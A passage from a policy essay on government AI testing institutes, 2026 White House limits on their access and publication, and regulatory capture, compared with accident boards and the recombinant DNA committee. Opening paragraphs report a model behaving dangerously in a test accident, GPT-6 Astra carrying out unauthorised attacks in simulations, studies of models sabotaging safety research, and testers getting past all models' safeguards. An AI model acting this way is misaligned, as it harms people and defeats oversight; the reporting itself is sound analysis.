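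The accident produced some of the institute's most striking evidence because it showed what capable agents might do outside an artificial exercise. It also showed that a body with no power over companies can put the public at risk through its own work. The institute itself disclosed the incident, described changes to its test environment on 1 October, and later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In September it also reported on a new evaluation of similar behaviour in simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

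### Which findings led to repairs

In a few clear cases, a finding led to a repair. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute also made documented changes to its test environment, though in that case the fault was its own.

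For most other findings, there is much less public evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, write that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. In March 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute had found "a large number" of them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Dozens of vulnerabilities across more than 30 models could mean only one or two per model. It is also hard to judge severity from the count, since one vulnerability might expose a single forbidden answer while another defeats all of a model's safeguards. In DSIT's annual report, the department's top official lists the institute's achievements as models tested, agreements signed, staff hired and a report published, all of which measure activity.

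Ministers describe the work in stronger terms. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* quotes Narayan as saying that the government works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". The best evidence for this in the *Trends Report* is a comparison of two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a general way to make the earlier model answer forbidden questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one.

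That is a large improvement, but it comes from comparing only two models, which the report doesn't name. Companies differ widely in how well they protect recent models, according to the report, so if the two models came from different companies, much of the gap could reflect which company cared more about safeguards. The report links the progress to extra layers of protection that several companies added, but doesn't say which of these they added in response to the institute's findings. The companies also had their own reasons to improve, so it is unclear how much credit the institute deserves.

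Other results suggest that the improvement is fragile. The experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. More capable models were hardly any better protected, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that works against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to get past a system's safeguards may no longer be a good measure of its safety.

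Some secrecy about flaws is sensible, because publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it would help attackers. But the institute could publish how many flaws it had reported, how many the companies had fixed and how long the fixes took. Those numbers would let outsiders judge whether the testing makes models safer, without revealing anything dangerous.

### A test platform that others reuse

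Inspect, the software UK AISI built to run its tests, has had a more visible effect. It handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as giving a model its tasks and tools, recording what it does and scoring the results. The institute released it for free in spring 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. In June 2026 it published more of its research software.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. DSIT calls it an international reference point. Other testers don't have to build the same system again, and this benefit did not depend on any company's permission. If every developer withdrew its models, people could still use Inspect on open-weight ones.

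But adoption of Inspect is only indirect evidence of greater safety, because a developer could run excellent tests with it and ignore the results. Wide use also means that a fault in the common scoring method could mislead several governments at once. Since Inspect is open source, outsiders at least have a chance to find such faults.

### Why companies agree

One reason for a company to accept a government test is that it gets skilled work for free. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on handling a virus would work in a laboratory, and fewer still have access to intelligence about real attackers. A flaw also harms a company much less if government testers report it privately before release than if criminals find it afterwards.

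Companies can also gain credibility. When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous, sceptics could dismiss the claim as advertising. They would find it harder to dismiss the same conclusion from a government institute that sells nothing. Good relations with government may also help sales. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and it has an agreement to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy.

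A third likely motive is the hope of lighter regulation. In its 2024 progress report, the British institute noted that the government had introduced no new AI legislation and warned that premature or overly broad rules could damage innovation. A developer could reasonably infer that cooperating would help avoid new legislation. It is hard to show that this hope influenced any particular company, since executives have little reason to admit it, and free expertise and reputation might have been reason enough to cooperate.

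These motives affect which tests a company will accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test would save a company $2 million of expert work but has a 5% chance of leading to a damaging publication costing $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the company refuses. If the institute promises enough confidentiality to reduce that chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the company agrees. The institute then gets to see the model, but the public learns less about it because of the confidentiality.

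If this reasoning is right, companies will welcome private tests for flaws they can fix, and resist tests that rank them against competitors or might delay a launch. The *Trends Report* fits this pattern fairly well. It combines results from many models, omits company names from its most sensitive comparisons, and says that it isn't meant to compare particular developers. A company may also cooperate less with an institute that has embarrassed it.

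The pattern has exceptions. UK AISI published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra and named OpenAI. It has also tested the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally and studied whether recent models would sabotage safety research. This work goes well beyond the easy cases of biology and hacking. Self-interest explains much of companies' willingness to give access voluntarily, but probably not all of it. They may also want to know the answers, or some of their staff may think outside testing is right.

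### The interruption of autumn 2026

A developer's willingness turned out to be insufficient in September 2026, when the US government intervened.

On 1 September Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). METR, a non-profit research group, tested the model for Anthropic. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

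Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it on 25 September. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

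The same official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's early access to Mythos Preview in April, unless the Americans had previously gone first without excluding the British.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying and says the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The lobbying may not have been the only cause. Two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats the reversal as part of a softer American position on AI safety.

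The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the request may have lasted longer. For Anthropic's models, the gap in access began by 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. It is unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. The first reports said that Anthropic had declined to provide it, but Butcher says that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing models. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

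The interruption probably did less harm to the institute's work than a complete loss of access would have. Fable 5.1 was on general release, so British testers could in principle study it like any other customer. But they lost the chance to report flaws before the launch and to test the version with looser safeguards, from which they would have learned the most about dangerous abilities. They published their results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, in the middle of the 17 days, though they may have done the testing earlier. Nobody has publicly identified a serious flaw that reached users because the institute was shut out, but such a flaw could easily go unnoticed if nobody looked for it.

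The White House had some reason to worry about security. The British institute had just had a serious accident with two American models, although no report links it to the request. But keeping models from an ally does little to reduce the larger risk that someone steals them from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, said in October that the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from doing this.

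The main lesson for legislators outside the United States is that voluntary access to an American model can require the consent of both the developer and the US government. The White House had already used its power over exports in June to temporarily block foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A British law giving the institute a right to see models would bind the companies but not the White House, so a company could face contradictory orders from two governments.

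The episode is much weaker evidence of whether companies would withdraw from testing on their own, because a government had pressured them. It also doesn't show that voluntary testing is equally fragile everywhere. CAISI relies on agreements too, but the developers' own government runs it and can create difficulties for a company that refuses. Britain had a minister who took up the cause and what Bloomberg called the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, whose work the companies had reason to value. A new institute in a smaller country would have had much less bargaining power.

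## What publication and recommendations can do without penalties

Testers who find something still need somebody to act on it. In 1869 Massachusetts set up a Board of Railroad Commissioners that had to rely almost entirely on publicity to get anyone to act on its findings. Its three members could investigate railroads and report to the legislature, but they couldn't order a company to change anything. In *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), the business historian Thomas McCraw describes how Charles Francis Adams Jr., the board's leading member, treated this weakness as an advantage. He expected managers to cooperate more readily with people who couldn't punish them, and expected well-documented reports to turn public opinion against any who refused.

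In August 1871 an express train ran into the back of a local train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. The board investigated and urged the state's railroads to adopt better brakes and signals, and many did. But newspapers were already attacking the company responsible, and it had to pay damages, so the board's report was only one of several pressures. Publicity could also help a company. When engineers on the Boston and Maine Railroad went on strike in 1877, the board published a report against them, and the strike failed.

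Conditions in Massachusetts suited this approach. The state was small and had lively newspapers, and managers knew that the legislature could pass a law if they ignored the board. It is hard to say how much Adams could have achieved without that threat.

### Who acts on a published finding

Embarrassment works best on organisations that the public knows by name, and it can work before a report exists. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, counts "safety actions", meaning changes that its investigations bring about without a formal recommendation. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 356, up 84% on the year before. In May 2025, for example, a Philadelphia-area light rail vehicle hit the post at the end of its track. While the investigation was still open, the transit agency cut the approach speed at stations where the track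 ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour and installed devices that automatically brake a train if it overshoots. The agency had its own good reasons to make these changes, but the investigators probably made them happen sooner.

Customers can also act on a finding if they have an alternative. CAISI has published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and an American business that reads about them can choose another model. Airline passengers and people who live beside a chemical plant have fewer choices. An insurer could help the plant's neighbours more by charging the owner extra until it fixes what investigators criticised. But insurers mostly set such terms in private, so outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens.

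Congress has deliberately limited the use of investigators' findings in lawsuits, where they could otherwise lead to large damages. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents. The law that governs it, reproduced in the board's *Legislative Authority*, bars anyone from using its conclusions or recommendations as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. A similar rule covers the NTSB. Companies probably speak more freely to investigators whose conclusions can't be used against them in such suits. Victims' lawyers have to prove the cause again for themselves, although they can use a public report to work out where to look.

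Finally, a regulator can turn a recommendation into a rule for a whole industry. Both accident boards rely heavily on this route, and Congress requires regulators to respond to their recommendations.

### Two accident boards that can only recommend

Neither board can fine a company or change a regulation. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Transportation Secretary to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must include a timetable for anything the Secretary accepts and reasons for anything refused, and the NTSB must put it online for free. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department have 180 days to answer the CSB, and they too must explain a refusal.

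In July 2026 the Transportation Department tightened its procedures for the first time since 1994, ordering its agencies to meet the NTSB at least quarterly about open recommendations (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The agencies must also report serious disagreements to the department's leadership, including impasses over the cost of a rule. An agency therefore has to bring a refusal to senior officials, which makes it harder to ignore a recommendation.

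The boards' results look like this:

| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations issued | Over 15,700 | 1,061 |
| Share of closed recommendations adopted | 82% | About 95% |
| Recommendations still waiting | 197 open after replies from federal transport agencies or the Coast Guard that the board found unacceptable | 129 open, from all recipients |
| Board seats filled in 2026 | Four of five | Two of five |

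The Chemical Safety Board's 95% comes from slightly older figures. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight* reported that recipients had adopted 843 of 1,019 recommendations and that 128 were still open. That leaves 891 closed, and 843 is about 95% of 891. The board's website now lists 88% of its recommendations as closed, but a board can also close a recommendation it has given up on.

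Both boards have had trouble keeping up with their investigations. When the CSB's current leadership took over in 2022, some of its cases dated back to 2016. It cleared that backlog in December 2023 with a small staff, now 42 people, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). At the end of September 2025 it had eight investigations open. The NTSB ended 2025 with 59 significant investigations open in aviation, rail, pipelines and hazardous materials alone. About twenty pages of its annual report list pipeline, railroad and transit accidents whose required investigations it did not complete.

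The CSB is in much more danger. The White House proposed abolishing it in 2025, but Congress kept its funding for fiscal 2026, as JD Supra's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* reports. In April 2026 the White House again proposed no funding, this time for the year beginning in October, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. The board was still working and holding public meetings in June. But it cannot act unless its two members agree, and a single member could not approve a report or recommendation, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). The first of the two members' terms ends in early 2027.

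### Whether design explains the difference

The CSB's higher adoption rate is weak evidence that it is the more successful board. Each board chooses what to recommend and grades the responses itself, so a board that asks only for easy changes will score well.

A board's adoption rate also depends on who receives its recommendations. If companies adopt 95% of what any board recommends and regulators adopt 60%, a board that sends four-fifths of its recommendations to companies will have an adoption rate of 88%, while one that divides them equally will have a rate of about 78%, even if their work is equally good. These numbers are invented, but the NTSB's figures for 2025 show a gap in the same direction. Of the recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard that it closed that year, 36 of 43 ended acceptably (84%). Of those to everyone else, mostly companies, states and associations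 with no legal duty to reply, 77 of 82 did (94%).

So a duty to reply does not by itself make a recipient more likely to agree. Regulators usually get the harder requests, since a company can retrain its staff in a month, while a federal rule may take years and impose costs on thousands of firms. The CSB has had the same experience with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety regulator. After a sulfuric acid tank exploded at a Delaware refinery in 2001, killing a worker, the CSB asked OSHA to extend its safety rules to such tanks. According to ISHN's *CSB chemical safety facility improvement is in slow mo*, OSHA had still not done so more than ten years later.

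OSHA did not always meet the duty to reply either. The CSB sent it recommendations on reactive chemicals in September 2002, and the 180 days ran out the following March. EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) reported that OSHA had not answered by 4 April and that nobody was likely to be penalised. SEJ's *Chemical Board to Rebuke Unacceptable Delay on U.S. Rules* describes how the CSB, under the Obama administration, considered publicly labelling OSHA's inaction on seven recommendations "unacceptable", which was about the strongest measure the board had.

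Even aviation's strong regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), often refuses NTSB recommendations. It received about 1,400 of them over 25 years. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that in nearly a quarter of these cases, the NTSB either judged the FAA's final response unacceptable or had to replace the recommendation with a new one after another crash. At the end of 2025, the NTSB had 60 open recommendations on which it found the FAA's response unacceptable, compared with 62 for the highway safety regulator and 4 for the transit regulator. The NTSB's design is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain these differences, though they must come partly from how many recommendations each agency receives.

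After the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, the response to the NTSB's recommendations depended heavily on what they required. Within six weeks the NTSB had found that the rules left too little space between helicopters on one route and aircraft using one of the airport's runways. It issued two urgent recommendations, and by its account the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report, a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations. Six months later the chairwoman said in an NTSB statement that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps. One proposal would require aircraft to carry equipment that displays nearby traffic. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that simulations suggested the equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The Secretary could restrict a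 helicopter route in a day, but the equipment would cost many owners money, and the House and Senate had backed different bills when Congress left for its August recess.

This evidence suggests that the two boards' advice fares differently mostly because it goes to different recipients. The boards have fairly similar legal designs, and the CSB can subpoena witnesses and enter a plant after a serious accident. But when the FAA accepts a recommendation, every airline may have to comply, whereas a chemical company that accepts one may change only a single plant. The number of adopted recommendations doesn't reflect this difference, so it probably understates the benefit of having a strong regulator to advise.

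An agency's design matters more for whether the public hears about a problem at all. In 1974 Congress moved the NTSB out of the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department's agencies. By law, no federal agency may review the CSB's reports before release. While the administration was trying to abolish the CSB, the board's two remaining members publicly opposed a plan to weaken rules on chemical disasters, calling it "a significant step backwards" (quoted in SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*). The chemical industry apparently values the board's reports too. Its main trade association said it was lobbying to keep the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

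### The order to stop publishing

CAISI has no regulator that is required to respond to it and no law that protects its reports. It therefore had to rely on publicity, which the White House partly took away in June 2026.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order cites national security as the reason for coordinating the work across agencies. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, worried that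 criminals or hostile states could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report can show an attacker which model is worth stealing and which of its safeguards are weak. The order also created a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. If CAISI published its own results for the same models, a careful reader might work out some of what the classified tests had found. Companies may also show testers more if they know that none of it will be made public.

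In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But he argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

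This seems the better position. The British institute published its results on Mythos Preview in April and on GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the American government had published nothing, it would have hidden little from a foreign intelligence service. It would mainly have deprived American buyers and legislators of their own government's assessment. CAISI could withhold its test tasks and any unfixed flaws and still say roughly how capable a model is and how well its safeguards held up.

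Officials with security clearances can still act on a secret finding. The administration blocked foreign users from two Anthropic models that same month, so it has power over developers. But when only the executive branch sees the results, customers and courts can't respond to them, and Congress can't easily judge whether the executive responded well. The White House has since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

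### What CAISI went on publishing

Reports that CAISI had stopped publishing seem inconsistent with its own website. The publications listed by NIST, its parent agency, include an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. They also include the joint assessment with the British institute from July and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. More recent items are practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

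The simplest explanation is that the pause applied only to American models, or soon came to. The list names no evaluation of an American model after June. All three Chinese models were open-weight, so a report on them could not expose anything a company had shown CAISI in confidence, and foreign governments could run their own tests. General guidance contains no test results. The pause may also have been broader at first and then relaxed within weeks, since the Journal had described it as temporary.

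Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, pointed to another gap in what CAISI published. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, he cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats 2026). The administration's own 2025 AI plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The letter also quotes the July assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, so Khanna knew that CAISI was still publishing some of its work.

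National security is a weak reason for withholding this kind of result. Anyone can ask an open-weight model about Tiananmen Square, and the answer wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. CAISI may have decided to spend its time on cyber risks, which would be defensible, but it could have said so. Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September, but as the senior member of the committee's minority party, he couldn't compel one.

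The public therefore lost less information from the halt than the first headlines suggested. CAISI had published little about American models even before June, and it continued its work on Chinese models with a narrower scope. The halt probably did more lasting damage to CAISI's credibility. Readers who find reports on the flaws of Chinese models but none on American ones can't tell whether the American models did better or officials withheld the results.

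### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also required a framework for the voluntary reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the administration finished it on time and arranged to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

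People outside those companies objected. Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the documents. A coalition from the left and the right also wanted the framework published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the previews had largely left out open-source developers. Semafor had noted in August that a company can hardly decide whether to volunteer if it has not seen the terms.

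The lawsuit produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, but in November it declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

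Keeping the framework secret weakens it as a standard, because people can't apply a document they haven't read. If it were public, a hospital could refuse to buy a model that had not gone through the review, and an insurer could offer better terms to a developer whose model had. A judge deciding whether a developer had been careless could ask whether it had followed the government's procedure.

Some of the framework may be secret for good reason, such as the cyber tests or the score at which a model counts as dangerous. A developer who knew that score might train a model to score just under it. But the framework presumably also covers who conducts a review, how long it lasts and what happens if the company disagrees with the result. Publishing those parts would help an attacker very little, and a small developer needs them to decide whether to take part.

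## How such bodies are captured, and by whom

The best-known theory of why anyone would want to control a public agency assumes the agency has powers that CAISI, OTA and the others never had. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. The state can coerce people, which no private citizen may do, and Stigler thought an industry with enough political influence would use that power to get subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products and help in fixing prices.

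He expected industries to prefer limits on competitors over cash subsidies, because companies have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracts. The Civil Aeronautics Board had regulated American airlines since 1938 and had not let any new trunk airline start by the time he wrote. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

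Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A later essay in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. But even a modest version of the theory implies that an industry should ignore a body without enforcement power, because such a body cannot pay, exclude or handicap anyone.

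### What a powerless body has that others want

Companies can benefit from such a body's reputation. The Massachusetts railroad commissioners could not order strikers back to work in 1877, but their report helped the railway win. An AI company would similarly benefit if a trusted institute described its model as safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that an honest institute catches 16 of them and never fails a safe one. It passes 84 models, 4 of them dangerous, so a model with a good report has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a captured institute passes everything, that chance is 20%. Buyers who think the institute is as likely to be captured as honest should put the risk at about 13%. A company therefore gains most from capturing a body that everyone still trusts, which gives it a reason to soften only the occasional report, and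 that restraint would also make the capture hard to detect.

An advisory body can also make future laws seem unnecessary. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to advise a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. The courts had left the commission with little power, and Olney thought it could be very useful to the railways because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and protected them from "hasty and crude legislation". He also expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the letter but warn that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission went on to do.

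Finally, an advisory body has inside information. A testing institute learns what several competing companies' unreleased models can do, where their safeguards fail and which rules officials are considering. A company would want this information about its rivals, and a government might want it before anyone else has it.

Advisory work can also come to confer benefits like those on Stigler's list. Under the American executive order of June 2026, companies that the government designates as "trusted partners" get new models early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the designation has no established criteria. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and an accreditation body to certify the firms that meet them. This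 may well be sensible, but established testing firms would have a strong motive to influence the requirements, which would determine who could compete for part of a market that the British government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily, often because an industry had a motive or because a decision happened to suit it. They set three requirements for anyone who makes the charge:

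- Say what the public interest is, in a form that other people could show to be mistaken.
- Show that policy shifted away from it and towards the special interest.
- Show that the special interest intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest of all American cases to meeting this demanding standard, but even there they find the third requirement hard to prove.

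The first requirement is difficult even before anyone looks at evidence. The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) notes that the usual definition of capture presupposes some idea of the public interest, so arguments about capture depend on a difficult counterfactual. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works fairly well for OTA, whose founding act described its task, but not for the British institute, which has no statute. Ministers wrote the institute's remit and can rewrite it, so the institute could follow its remit perfectly even if ministers had captured it. Its founding announcements are a much weaker standard than a law, but they can't be amended afterwards.

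The third requirement, proof of intent, also has a drawback. Carpenter and Moss accept that it will cause people to miss some real cases of capture, because companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. They prefer this to seeing capture where there is none, an error they think is much more common and which critics often use to argue for abolishing an agency.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, a special interest reduces the good an agency does, but the public is still better off with the agency than without it. In strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the agency. They use "corrosive capture" for influence that weakens regulation, as opposed to influence that produces the rules against newcomers that worried Stigler. In a body that only tests and advises, corrosive capture would presumably show up as fewer tests, later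 reports and vaguer wording.

Carpenter and Moss write mostly about capture by industry, but they allow that other interests can capture an agency. Government is a harder case because it usually has lawful authority over the oversight body. Voters elect governments partly to set priorities, so a minister who tells an institute to study cyberattacks before bias is doing her job. It seems reasonable to speak of capture only when officials repeatedly use their control to protect themselves or a favoured company at the expense of the body's public purpose.

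### Four routes to control

The most familiar route to capture is through jobs and money. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the Federal Communications Commission who left for a senior post at Comcast, which the commission regulated, little more than a year after a series of industry-friendly decisions. They call capture plausible in that case but far from proved. The effect of job prospects on AI testers is less clear. Someone who hopes to work for a company might go easy on it, or might try to impress it by finding a flaw that its own staff missed. A researcher could check by comparing how testers treated a company they later joined with how their colleagues treated it.

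A body may also depend for its information on the companies it watches. If a company can stop cooperating at any time, the staff will think about that when they draft a critical report, even if the company has made no threat. Economists have also modelled explicit threats, in which an industry frightens an official who would otherwise serve the public.

A shared professional outlook is harder to classify. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where officials come to see problems the way the industry they deal with does, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the industry deliberately brought it about and the public was worse off as a result. This restriction matters for expert bodies because a committee of biologists who honestly think like biologists may overlook the same risk for thirty years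 without being captured under this definition.

The last route is control by the government of the day, which can choose a body's leaders, set its budget and decide what it may publish. A company can also use this route if it persuades the government to do something the company could not have got from the body's staff.

Research on AI policy has mostly concerned influence by companies. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry shapes American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, thirteen mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned information management. These are informed opinions about how influence works and don't show that anyone captured a particular agency. By late 2026 the more pressing worry about the American testing centre was influence from the White House, although critics partly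 feared that the White House would act on the industry's behalf.

### OTA and the gene-splicing committee

OTA came closest to capture in 1977, when members of its board accused Senator Kennedy of running it for his political ends. If they were right, the episode meets part of the standard. But the next director soon took hiring away from the board, and nobody has shown that Kennedy changed the findings of a study. Capture is plausible for that short period. Critics later complained that OTA favoured bigger government. The charge of capture is unsupported for those years, because the critics did not identify an interest that caused the bias, and by then OTA had mixed panels and a board split evenly between the parties.

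The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) is a harder case, because the people with an interest in loose rules were well placed to write them. Some also stood to make money. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, three months before the Asilomar meeting. Paul Berg, one of the meeting's organisers, already knew about the plan. Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the techniques, went on to commercialise them, which led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. His university later broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

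In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, ordered NIH to put non-scientists on RAC. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested, fearing that lay members would not understand the issues. Their protest failed. Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that 14 new members joined on 29 December 1978, six of them non-biologists. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chairman.

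The protest shows that some leading scientists wanted to keep the committee to themselves. But most of the relaxation of the containment rules came after they had lost that argument, so the absence of outsiders can't explain it. In July 1981 RAC exempted experiments in *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, after representatives of the local biosafety committees wrote to ask for changes. That meets two of the three requirements fairly well, since the rules changed and people close to the regulated scientists had asked for the change. It doesn't meet the third, that the change go against the public interest. Good evidence had shown by then that this work was much safer than people had feared, and rules that no longer protected anyone burdened the public as well as biologists.

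A better test came in April 1981, when two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A captured committee would have had good reason to accept. RAC sent the proposal to a working group, which did not agree to make the rules voluntary. After several rounds of compromise drafts, the group's chairman, Susan Gottesman, proposed a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of some experiments. RAC adopted her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3. Even if all six non-biologists appointed in 1978 were still members and voted with the majority, the other members supported it by 11 to 3.

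This is fairly strong evidence against capture, but Olney's letter suggests another reading. Several bills to regulate gene splicing had failed in Congress in the preceding years, and a senator had introduced another in 1980. A scientist who wanted to avoid a law might well have preferred to keep mandatory guidelines that NIH hardly ever enforced, because a voluntary code would have encouraged Congress to try again. The vote is consistent with both a sincere concern for safety and a shrewd effort to protect the profession.

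RAC's later decisions are just as ambiguous. It voted 22 to 0 against a blanket ban on transferring genes in mammals, citing the importance of such experiments for research and possible treatments, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. On a question with an obvious ethical side, a unanimous vote could mean that the lay members had adopted the scientists' outlook, or simply that a blanket ban was a bad idea. RAC also began reviewing human gene transfer, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes, which subjected researchers to more scrutiny. A later RAC roster lists the head of Georgetown University's medical centre as chairman and a principal investigator at a gene therapy centre among the members. RAC would have struggled to judge gene therapy without such people, but they had colleagues and careers in the field.

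The evidence therefore does not support a finding of capture in the loosening of the K-12 rules. The broader charge, that biologists arranged the whole system to keep outsiders away from their work, is plausible, since they had the motive and some of them tried. But the second requirement for capture is a shift, and one can't be shown here because scientists designed the system from the beginning, so there is no earlier, more independent RAC to compare it with.

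### The British institute and the companies it tests

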